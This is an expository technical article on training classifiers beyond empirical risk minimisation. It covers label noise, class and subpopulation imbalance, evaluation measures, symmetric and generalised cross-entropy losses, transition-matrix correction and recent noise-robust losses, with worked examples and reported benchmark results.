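# Label noise, class imbalance and subpopulation imbalance: training objectives beyond empirical risk minimisation

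## Empirical risk minimisation and three flaws in labelled data

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the usual way to train a classifier, a program that assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers collect examples, label each one, and pick the model with the lowest average error on them. Flaws in the examples therefore carry over to the model. Some labels are wrong, and some classes have thousands of examples while others have a handful. Some subpopulations are rare, or don't follow the usual link between a feature and a label, so the feature misleads the model. Researchers have proposed many objectives that amend or replace ERM to address these flaws, with mixed results.

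### The objective and its assumptions

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its true class and $P$ for the distribution of pairs $(x, y)$ that the classifier will meet in use. A loss function $\ell(h(x), y)$ scores the prediction of a model $h$, with higher values for worse predictions. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. A small change in a neural network's parameters usually leaves that loss unchanged, which gives training nothing to follow, so practitioners substitute a smooth loss. The commonest is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the labelled class. The population risk of a model is its expected loss:

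$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x), y)]$$

Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can compute this. ERM puts the average over $n$ training examples in its place:

$$\hat{h}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of candidate models. *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1991) sets out the conditions under which the average loss can replace the population risk. Inputs are drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, and a "supervisor" labels each one according to a fixed conditional distribution. If $\mathcal{H}$ is not too rich for the number of examples, the average loss is then close to the population risk for every model in $\mathcal{H}$ at once, so the model that minimises the average loss nearly minimises the population risk.

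ERM assumes that the training labels come from the true $P(y \mid x)$ and that the same distribution holds in training and in use. If either assumption fails, more data does not fix the problem, because the average loss converges to the risk under the wrong distribution. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf et al., 2026) lists both failures and a third that more data does fix, which is that a small sample puts no weight on the inputs it misses.

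### Wrong labels

Label noise means that the recorded label $\tilde{y}$ sometimes differs from the true label $y$. The noise transition matrix $T$ holds the probabilities of each confusion:

$$T_{ij}(x) = P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i, x)$$

Under uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the other $K-1$ classes, so $T_{ij} = \varepsilon/(K-1)$ for $i \neq j$. Class-conditional noise allows a different row of $T$ for each class, so trucks may often be mislabelled as automobiles but almost never as frogs. In both models, the chance of each error is the same for all images of a class. Under instance-dependent noise, it can also vary with the image, so a blurred truck can be more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one.

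Papers also use the terms "noisy completely at random", "noisy at random" and "noisy not at random", but not consistently. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) maps them onto uniform, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise, respectively. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) reserves "not at random" for corruption by an adversary and classes instance-dependent noise as "at random".

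Uniform noise does the least harm, and for two classes and the 0–1 loss the reason takes a few lines. Let the noise rate be $\eta < 1/2$ and the model's true error $R$. The model disagrees with a recorded label in two cases: it is wrong and the label is honest, with probability $(1-\eta)R$, or it is right and the label is flipped, with probability $\eta(1-R)$. Added together, these give

$$R_{\text{noisy}} = \eta + (1 - 2\eta)R$$

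The noisy error rises with the true error, so the model that is best on clean labels is also best on noisy ones, in expectation. But noise narrows the gap between models, so telling them apart takes more data. At $\eta = 0.2$, two models with true errors of 5% and 10% have noisy errors of 23% and 26%, a gap of three points instead of five. For a finite set of models, Diochnos derives a sufficient sample size that grows with $1/(1-2\eta_b)^2$, where $\eta_b$ is a known upper limit on the noise rate. This factor is about 2.8 when $\eta_b = 0.2$ and 25 when $\eta_b = 0.4$.

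The guarantee does not carry over to class-conditional noise. Suppose annotators record 60% of true positives as negative and 10% of true negatives as positive. On the true positives, a perfect classifier disagrees with 60% of the recorded labels, while a classifier that labels everything negative disagrees with only 40%. On the true negatives, both disagree with 10%. ERM therefore selects the all-negative classifier over the perfect one, and a larger sample makes that choice more certain.

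*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu et al., 2021) measured how much noise human labels contain on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each image, and the resulting label sets are known as CIFAR-10N. With one worker's label per image, the error rate is 17.23% in the first set and about 18% in the other two. A majority vote reduces it to 9.03%. The "worst" set, a stress test that no ordinary labelling process would produce, uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one and has an error rate of 40.21%.

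If the three workers had erred independently at their average rate, about 44% of the images would have at least one wrong label. The actual figure is 40%, so the workers' errors overlapped somewhat on the same images, as one would expect if some classes or images are harder than others. Wei and colleagues found that workers confused trucks and automobiles with each other at rates of roughly 25–30%, far above the rate for most pairs of classes. Their statistical tests suggested that errors also depended on the individual image.

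Labels scraped from the web can be as noisy as the worst CIFAR-10N set. Xiao, Xia and colleagues built Clothing1M in *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification* (2015) by gathering more than a million pictures from shopping sites and assigning each to one of 14 garment types using keywords in the seller's text. They then corrected 72,409 labels by hand. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report a noise rate of 38.26% in the subset of images that have both a clean and a noisy label. The errors again depend on the image. For example, the hoodies that sellers listed as windbreakers or jackets tend to look alike.

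### Classes of unequal size

With $n_k$ training examples in class $k$, the imbalance ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\max_k n_k}{\min_k n_k}$$

*Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026) reports that real datasets often have imbalance ratios between 10 and more than 1,000. *Using Set Learning to Improve Set-Valued Classifiers on Long-tailed Data* (2026) gives a ratio of 7,694 across the 22,622 species in BIOSCAN-5M, a biological image collection. Label noise can also make a balanced dataset imbalanced. CIFAR-100 has exactly 500 training images in each of its 100 classes, but the workers Wei and colleagues hired used the label "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" about 200 times.

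The usual formal setting, which *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) adopts, assumes that each class looks the same in training and testing and that only the class proportions differ. By Bayes' rule, a well-fitted model's predictions depend on the training proportions as well as on appearance. Suppose a picture's appearance alone favours the rare class by ten to one, but the training set has a hundred times as many examples of the common class. The odds are then ten to one for the common class, and the model gives the rare class a probability of about 9%.

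ERM minimises average error over the training distribution, so whether imbalance is a flaw depends on how the model will be used. If a disease is as rare in the clinic as in the training data and all errors are equally serious, ERM has the right objective, although there may still be too few cases for the model to learn to recognise the disease. Most research on long-tailed data uses tests that weight every class equally, and ERM does not optimise for that.

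### Rare groups and misleading backgrounds

A subpopulation, or group, is a subset of the data that shares an attribute and usually also a label. The standard example is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built to separate what a bird looks like from where it stands. They cut birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups, two of whose sizes follow from the 95:5 split:

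| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | about 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | about 184 | 3,498 |

Landbirds on land make up 73% of the set and waterbirds on land 1.2%. ERM's objective is the average of the groups' losses, each weighted by its share of the data:

$$\hat{R}(h) = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat{R}_g(h)$$

A model that misclassifies all 56 images of waterbirds on land can therefore still reach 98.8% average accuracy. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors more heavily, but it still gives every image equal weight in the average. If the model gives the correct class a probability of only 10% on all 56 images, their mean loss is 2.3, which adds 0.027 to the overall average. Cutting the mean loss on the largest group by 0.037 would offset this. Correcting the errors on the small group therefore reduces the average loss only slightly, and by even less if it raises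 the loss on other groups.

Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When they penalised large weights so heavily that the network could no longer fit every training image, accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while average test accuracy was still 95.7%. The weighting argument fits this second network well, because its errors fell where they added least to the average loss. The argument explains the first network less well, because that network classified every training image correctly, including the 56, yet misclassified 40% of new images of the same kind.

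### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

"Subpopulation shift" is the general term for a change in group proportions between training and use. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split it into four kinds. They treat an input as a set of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ that indicate the label, such as the bird's shape, plus attributes $a$ that need not, such as the background. Bayes' rule gives

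$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is assumed to stay the same between training and use. The second measures how much more likely the attribute becomes given the label, and the third is the class's share of the data.

In the Waterbirds dataset, the background and the class imbalance can together outweigh the evidence from a bird's shape. Suppose a bird's shape is 19 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. If the classes were equally common and the background were uninformative, the bird would be a waterbird with probability 95%. But land is 19 times as common behind landbirds as behind waterbirds, so if background and shape are unrelated within each class, a land background cancels the evidence from the shape. Landbirds also outnumber waterbirds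 by 3.3 to one, so the prediction becomes "landbird", with a probability of 77%.

A spurious correlation skews the second factor because the attribute accompanies one label in training but is no longer linked to it in use. Class imbalance skews the third factor. Attribute imbalance means that one value of an attribute is much rarer than another in training. Yang and colleagues also place it in the second factor, but this is less clear-cut. If the attribute is independent of the label, its rarity cancels out of that fraction, and the damage comes from having few examples of the rare value to learn from.

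The last kind, which they call attribute generalisation, concerns attributes that are absent from training. For their version of NICO++, a collection of 60 classes photographed in six settings such as grass, rock and water, they removed from training every pairing of class and setting with fewer than 75 pictures. Giving rare examples more weight cannot help with these pairings, because the training data contains no examples of them.

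A weakness of the scheme is that its split depends on what the network has learned. If the core features fully determined the label, the second factor would equal 1 for the true class and no background could mislead the model. The formula therefore describes a model that identifies the bird's shape with some uncertainty, which is realistic for a network. Real datasets also mix the kinds, and Waterbirds has the first three at once. Sagawa and colleagues treat MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" tend to accompany contradictions, as a spurious correlation, while Yang and colleagues treat it as attribute imbalance. The distinction still matters in practice because the methods in Yang and colleagues' benchmark consistently beat ERM only on spurious correlations and class imbalance.

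### Measures

Average accuracy is the share of all examples that a model classifies correctly. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies within each class, so a small class counts as much as a large one. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate.

The other measures use the model's probabilities or scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, the probability of the predicted class, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

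$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_k(x_i) - \mathbb{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2$$

Lower is better for both. The Brier score also rewards a model for separating the classes, which ECE does not.

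AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a model detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, for instance, count images from the in-distribution test set as positives and images from unrelated datasets as negatives.

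These measures can give sharply conflicting results. Take two hypothetical crude classifiers, applied to images in the Waterbirds training proportions. One uses only the background and is always 95% confident. The other always predicts "landbird" with 76.8% confidence, the true share of landbirds.

| Measure | Background only | Always "landbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95.0% | 76.8% |
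| Balanced accuracy | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.095 | 0.356 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy reveals the second classifier's failure but not the first's, because the background predicts the correct label for 95% of each class. Calibration reveals neither failure, since both classifiers are perfectly calibrated. Only worst-group accuracy shows that the first has learned nothing about birds, and computing it requires defining the groups and labelling enough examples of each. To get stable figures, Sagawa and colleagues had to split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in their validation and test sets, and they reweighted the groups to the training proportions when reporting average accuracy. Few real applications can create extra examples of a rare group in this way.

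### What a robust objective can change

Methods that depart from ERM can alter the loss function, the weights of the examples or the distribution over which they minimise. The first two are visible in a weighted version of the training objective:

$$\min_{h} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(h(x_i), \tilde{y}_i)$$

ERM sets every $w_i$ to $1/n$. Changing the loss $\ell$ can limit the influence of any single wrong label or correct for known confusions between classes. Changing the weights can give a rare class or group more influence, or remove a suspect example by setting its weight to zero. Resampling, which repeats or discards examples, has the same effect on the average objective as changing the weights.

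Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single training distribution with a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of plausible ones and minimises the worst case:

$$\min_{h} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(h(x), y)]$$

If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every mixture of a few named groups, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the objective becomes that group's loss, which is group DRO. The three options overlap, since any fixed set of weights amounts to a fixed distribution over the examples. Hanselle and colleagues fit many of the existing methods into one general formula. In group DRO, though, the weights depend on the model and shift during training towards whichever group currently has the highest loss.

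## Loss functions that tolerate or correct for wrong labels

Write $p$ for the probability that a network gives to an example's recorded label. Cross-entropy, $-\log p$, has a slope of $-1/p$, so it gets steeper without limit as $p$ falls. Training changes $p$ through the network's raw class scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which the softmax function turns into probabilities: $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. With respect to the score of the recorded class, the slope is

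$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z_{\tilde y}} = -(1-p)$$

The size of this slope, $1-p$, determines how strongly the example influences the network's training. Suppose a network gives truck images a probability of 99% for "truck" and 1% for "frog". A truck image labelled "truck" then has an influence of 0.01, and one labelled "frog" has an influence of 0.99. If 10% of the truck images are labelled "frog", their total influence is eleven times that of the correctly labelled ones.

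If a network treated all these images alike, this would only lower its confidence. It would settle at a probability of 90% for "truck", so its prediction would still be correct. But a large network can use incidental details of one photograph to reproduce that photograph's wrong label, which researchers call memorisation.

### General patterns first, errors later

Networks memorise wrong labels late in training. At first, the gradients from thousands of correctly labelled images of trucks point in similar directions, while those from scattered wrong labels point in many directions and partly cancel out. Once the network fits the correct labels, their gradients shrink, and the wrong labels account for most of the remaining gradient. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, plotted accuracy during training on CIFAR-100 under five kinds of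 noise. Accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off or fell under several of them, even with losses designed for noisy labels.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, used cross-entropy to train a small network on CIFAR-10 with uniform label noise, then tested it on correct labels after the last epoch (pass through the training data). Accuracy was 75.3% with 20% noise, 58.5% with 40%, 39.2% with 60% and 19.0% with 80%. Each figure is within five percentage points of the share of training labels that were correct, so the network's error rate on new images was close to the error rate in its training labels.

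Early stopping uses the version of the network saved at the epoch with the highest accuracy on held-out data, before it memorises most of the errors. This can raise accuracy by several percentage points. On CIFAR-100N, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10N, about 40% of the human labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues report 49.3% accuracy for cross-entropy after the last epoch, while Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, report 55.5% for the best epoch. The training set-ups may differ, and picking the best epoch by test accuracy inflates the result, since it uses correct labels that a practitioner may not have.

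Held-out data with noisy labels can be used to choose the training epoch when the noise is uniform, because the epoch that scores best on them is also the best in expectation, unless the noise is extreme. This is not guaranteed when the noise is class-conditional.

Ordinary regularisation also slows memorisation. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights, separately for each loss. Their cross-entropy baseline reached 69.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, eleven points higher than Wang and colleagues reported for the same type of network. Some of the reported gains from new losses may therefore come from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines.

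### Symmetric losses

A loss is symmetric if its values for all $K$ possible labels add up to the same constant $C$, whatever the model predicts:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(h(x), k) = C$$

Under uniform noise, an example keeps its true label $y$ with probability $1-\eta$ and gets each wrong label with probability $\eta/(K-1)$. The expected loss on noisy labels is therefore

$$R_{\text{noisy}}(h) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[(1-\eta)\,\ell(h(x),y) + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\ell(h(x),k)\Bigr]$$

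By symmetry, the sum over the wrong labels equals $C - \ell(h(x),y)$. Substituting this gives

$$R_{\text{noisy}}(h) = \Bigl(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Bigr)R(h) + \frac{\eta C}{K-1}$$

The noise only rescales and shifts the clean risk. As long as $\eta < (K-1)/K$, the scale factor is positive and the same model minimises both the clean and the noisy risk. With ten classes, the limit is 90% noise. The 0–1 loss is symmetric, and with two classes its formula reduces to $\eta + (1-2\eta)R$, the expression derived earlier for the error rate.

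Mean absolute error (MAE) is also symmetric. It sums the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label, which gives $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the recorded label. Most papers drop the factor of 2, and the values $1-p_k$ then sum to $K-1$ over all $K$ labels. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its sum over the labels, $-\sum_k \log p_k$, has no upper limit.

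The theorem is weaker than it looks because it concerns expected risk, not the loss on a finite training set. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training with cross-entropy would also lead to the right class under uniform noise, because the model would give the true class a probability of $1-\eta$ and every other class less. On a finite training set, a network that memorises every wrong label has an MAE of zero. If MAE resists noise in practice, the likelier reason is that its gradient with respect to the class scores, $p(1-p)$, is tiny when the network gives the label a low probability $p$.

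The same property makes MAE slow to train. An untrained network spreads its probability over all the classes, so with 100 classes $p$ starts near 0.01. MAE's gradient is then about a hundred times smaller than cross-entropy's, on correct labels as well as wrong ones. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-100 labels and got 16.7% accuracy with MAE and 77.3% with cross-entropy. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so $p$ starts near 0.1. MAE got 88.8% there and cross-entropy 93.5%. With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, MAE got 84.3% and cross-entropy 69.7%.

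### Generalised cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise in 2018, generalised cross-entropy (GCE):

$$\ell_q = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

At $q = 1$ this is MAE, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy. Its pull is $p^q(1-p)$, which lies between theirs:

| Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | GCE, $q=0.5$ | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.0099 |
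| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.285 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.354 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.090 |

On CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, Wang and colleagues report 58.0% accuracy for GCE and 38.0% for cross-entropy. On clean labels, GCE reaches 64.1% and cross-entropy 71.0%. They argue that GCE still overfits some errors because its slope with respect to $p$, like cross-entropy's, goes to infinity as $p$ approaches zero. This overstates the problem, because GCE's gradient with respect to the class scores goes to zero there. But that gradient shrinks more slowly than MAE's, and at $p = 0.01$ it is still ten times as large.

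### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

Symmetric losses require no knowledge of the noise, whereas loss correction uses the noise transition matrix $T$, which has a row for each true class and a column for each recorded label. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trace loss correction to a 2013 paper by Natarajan and colleagues on two-class problems, which Patrini and colleagues extended to many classes.

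Backward correction changes the loss so that the noise averages out. Let $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ be the column of losses that a prediction would incur under each possible label. The corrected losses are

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}^{\leftarrow} = T^{-1}\boldsymbol{\ell}$$

and training uses the entry for the recorded label. For an example of true class $i$, the expected corrected loss is row $i$ of $T$ times $T^{-1}\boldsymbol{\ell}$. Since $TT^{-1}$ is the identity matrix, the result is exactly the clean loss $\ell_i$. This works for any loss and any invertible $T$.

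Take two classes with 20% of labels flipped in each direction:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.6}\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & -0.2\\ -0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the true class is positive and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. The ordinary cross-entropy is 0.105 for a positive label and 2.303 for a negative one. After correction, the losses are

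$$\text{positive label: } \frac{0.8(0.105)-0.2(2.303)}{0.6} = -0.627$$

$$\text{negative label: } \frac{0.8(2.303)-0.2(0.105)}{0.6} = 3.035$$

The average, $0.8(-0.627) + 0.2(3.035)$, equals the clean loss of 0.105. Researchers apply the same two-class formula to preference pairs, where the label records which of two answers a person preferred.

The negative value is a problem because the corrected loss has no lower limit. When the recorded label agrees with the model, the loss keeps falling as confidence rises, to −1.52 at a probability of 0.99 and −2.30 at 0.999. The occasional loss of 3.035 is supposed to offset this, but each training image usually has only one recorded label, so a network that memorises every label, including the wrong ones, can push the average corrected loss towards minus infinity. The correction also makes the loss noisier, because it multiplies the gap between the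 two values by $1/(1-2\eta)$, which is 1.7 at 20% noise and 5 at 40%.

Forward correction leaves the loss alone and changes the prediction. It converts the network's class probabilities into probabilities for the recorded label,

$$\tilde p_j = \sum_i p_i\,T_{ij}$$

and applies cross-entropy to $\tilde p_{\tilde y}$. In the example, the model expects a positive label with probability $0.8(0.9) + 0.2(0.1) = 0.74$, so the loss is 0.301 for a positive label and 1.347 for a negative one. It can never be negative, and it cannot exceed $-\log 0.2 = 1.609$. It no longer averages to the clean loss, but with enough data the best fit to the recorded labels is the one where $p$ equals the true class probabilities. Forward correction also weakens the pull of an implausible label. For a negative label on this image, the pull is 0.21, compared with 0.90 for plain cross-entropy. Memorising the label would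 still reduce the loss, from 1.347 to 0.223.

### Estimating the matrix

$T$ is usually unknown. One way to estimate it uses anchor points, which are images that certainly belong to a given class, so their recorded labels follow that class's row of $T$. A developer can therefore train an ordinary network on the noisy labels, find the image with the highest predicted probability of being a truck, and use all the network's predicted probabilities for that image as the truck row. The network must not have memorised the noisy labels yet, or its probabilities will be close to 0 and 1 and the data will look free of noise. A developer can also obtain correct labels for a small sample and count how often each true class was recorded under each label. VolMinNet, a method from 2021, learns $T$ and the classifier together.

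An error in the matrix carries over to the model. In the two-class example, suppose the true flip rate is 20% but the developer assumes 10%. Backward correction then removes only part of the noise, and the expected loss is the same as with an uncorrected flip rate of 12.5%. If the developer assumes 30%, the expected loss for a positive example is $1.25\,\ell_+ - 0.25\,\ell_-$, which has no lower limit, so training diverges even with unlimited data. Forward correction stays finite but gives the wrong confidence. With the 30% assumption, an image that is truly positive with probability 70% gets a prediction of 80%.

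Assuming the wrong noise rate for each class can also change the predicted class. Suppose the developer assumes that 40% of positive labels and no negative labels are flipped, when the true rate is 20% for both. An image with a 45% probability of being positive then gets a positive label 47% of the time. Forward correction estimates the image's probability of being positive as $0.47/0.6 = 78\%$, which changes the prediction from negative to positive.

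The transition matrix is harder to estimate when there are more classes. A matrix for 100 classes has 9,900 free entries, and CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images. On CIFAR-100N, Birrell and Ebrahimi list accuracies of 57.0% for forward correction and 57.8% for VolMinNet at the best epoch, compared with 55.5% for cross-entropy and 56.7% for GCE. These gains are small given that about 40% of the labels are wrong. Two likely reasons are estimation error and the inability of a single matrix to describe errors that depend on the image.

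### Losses from 2025 and 2026, on simulated and human errors

Recent losses are mostly designed to keep the robustness of MAE without its slow early training. Wang and colleagues add a constant to the probability, giving $-\log(p+a)$, so that the slope cannot exceed $1/a$. They call the ratio of a loss's steepest slope to its shallowest the variation ratio. It is infinite for cross-entropy, 1 for MAE and $(1+a)/a$ for the new loss. They also bound an exponential loss, $a^{-p}$, in the same way. In most experiments they add normalised cross-entropy, which is the cross-entropy for the recorded label divided by the sum of the cross-entropies for all labels.

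Lemire Paquin and colleagues make any loss symmetric by subtracting its average over the $K$ labels. Applied to cross-entropy, this leaves $-z_{\tilde y} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k$, which is linear in the scores $z_k$. The gradient with respect to the scores then has the same size for every example, however plausible its label is, so correct labels have more influence than the others because there are more of them. Their α-MAE mixes this linear loss with a rescaled MAE. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, it reaches 74.0% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for plain MAE.

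Hu and Ma suspect that when a network memorises a wrong label, it also raises the probabilities of several unrelated classes. One part of their loss therefore compares the recorded class with each other class using $p/(p+p_k)$, where $p$ and $p_k$ are the two classes' predicted probabilities. They call one version BQF. *Joint Asymmetric Loss* (JAL) combines normalised cross-entropy with a modified squared error.

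The table gives accuracies for the same two types of network at noise rates of about 40%. The human labels for CIFAR-10 are the "worst" label set from CIFAR-10N.

| Loss | Reported by | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, simulated image-dependent | CIFAR-10, human | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, simulated image-dependent | CIFAR-100, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Wang and colleagues | 58.5% | 57.3% | 62.0% | 38.0% | 41.7% | 49.3% |
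| GCE | Wang and colleagues | 83.7% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 58.0% | 56.8% | 50.1% |
| Bounded exponential, with normalised cross-entropy | Wang and colleagues | 87.4% | 86.9% | 81.4% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 58.3% |
| JAL | Hu and Ma | 87.1% | 86.5% | 81.2% | 64.4% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| BQF | Hu and Ma | 87.6% | 86.7% | 81.8% | 64.6% | 64.1% | 59.8% |
| α-MAE | Lemire Paquin and colleagues | 88.2% | – | 81.3% | 65.9% | – | 59.4% |

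The newest losses are within about two points of one another in every column, so the choice between them matters little, and far less than the kind of noise. The robust losses do almost as well on simulated image-dependent noise as on uniform noise, but five to eight points worse on human errors. Cross-entropy does better on human errors than on uniform noise. As a result, the bounded exponential loss's advantage over cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 27 points under uniform noise to nine under human errors, and GCE's shrinks from 20 points to less than one.

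A likely explanation is that people confuse classes that look alike. When a worker mislabels a truck as an automobile, a network may also give "automobile" a probability of 40%. These losses discount labels with a very low $p$, so they do not discount this one. MAE's gradient with respect to the label's logit is in fact largest at $p = 0.5$. The simulated image-dependent noise evidently lacks this feature of human errors, so it is a poor substitute for them.

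With labels scraped from the web, the gain depends on the dataset. On Clothing1M, the method of Wang and colleagues raises accuracy only slightly, from 68.1% with cross-entropy to 70.1%. On 50 classes of WebVision, another collection of web images, $-\log(p+a)$ raises accuracy from 61.2% to 69.7%.

Birrell and Ebrahimi change the weights of the examples instead of the loss. Their method, ANTIDOTE, minimises over both the model and a set of distributions close to the training data:

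$$\min_h \; \min_{Q:\,D(Q\|P_n)\le\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$$

Here $P_n$ is the training data and $D$ measures how far $Q$ departs from it. ANTIDOTE has an inner minimum where DRO has a maximum, so it lowers the weight of high-loss examples instead of raising it. In the main version, each weight is proportional to $e^{-\ell/\lambda}$, and the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ during training. The developer must choose $\delta$, which limits how much of the data the method can ignore. ANTIDOTE reaches 62.2% on CIFAR-100N at the best epoch, nearly seven points above cross-entropy. Other methods go further and remove or relabel suspect examples.

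Better features help more than any of these losses. In *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report results for a linear classifier on frozen features from DINOv2, an image model that Meta pretrained without labels. With no correction for noise, the classifier reaches 95.7% accuracy on the "worst" CIFAR-10N labels and 83.2% on CIFAR-100N. The comparison is uneven, because the pretraining used far more images. But a linear classifier on fixed features has much less capacity to memorise individual errors, and the result suggests that the harm wrong labels do under ERM depends heavily on which parts of the network are trained. Adding a term that favours examples whose recorded label scores well above every other label raises the figures to 97.2% and 84.0%.

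### Does the uniform-noise guarantee cover errors that depend on the image?

Let the noise rate $\eta(x)$ vary between images, while the errors still spread evenly over the wrong classes. For a symmetric loss, the earlier derivation now gives

$$R_{\text{noisy}}(h) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(1-\frac{K\eta(x)}{K-1}\Bigr)\ell(h(x),y)\Bigr] + \text{constant}$$

The scale factor is now inside the average, where it weights each image. With ten classes, a sharp photograph with a 10% noise rate gets a weight of 0.89 and a blurred one with a 50% rate gets 0.44. If some model has zero clean loss on every image, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the minimiser has lower accuracy on the blurred photographs in exchange for higher accuracy on the sharp ones. This is why, as Lemire Paquin and colleagues note, the extensions to non-uniform noise assume a best classifier with zero true risk.

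When some label errors are more likely than others, MAE needs a further condition to tolerate them. For a single image, let $w_k$ be the probability that its recorded label is $k$, and $p_k$ the probability the model assigns to $k$. MAE's expected value is $1-\sum_k w_k p_k$, which is lowest when the model assigns all its probability to the most likely recorded label, so the prediction is right only if that label is the true one. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on asymmetric losses, a wider family that needs the same condition. If annotators record 60% of blurred trucks as automobiles, the condition fails, and no loss can correct this, because the noisy data look exactly like data in which most of those images really are automobiles.

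The newer theorems relax these conditions only in part. The variation-bounded paper bounds how much training on noisy labels can increase a model's clean risk. For $-\log(p+a)$ with $a=5$, ten classes and 40% uniform noise, the bound is 0.016, while the loss varies by at most 1.2. Under image-dependent noise, the bound depends on the smallest margin, across all images, by which the true label is more probable than a wrong one. If that margin is one percentage point and 60% of labels are correct on average, the bound is 12.2, which is ten times the loss's range and therefore gives no guarantee.

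Birrell and Ebrahimi let the choice of wrong label vary with the image, but their main theorem requires every image to have the same overall error rate. Shi and colleagues allow arbitrary noise, but their result includes a term for the average distance between the noisy and clean labels, and this term remains however much data is used.

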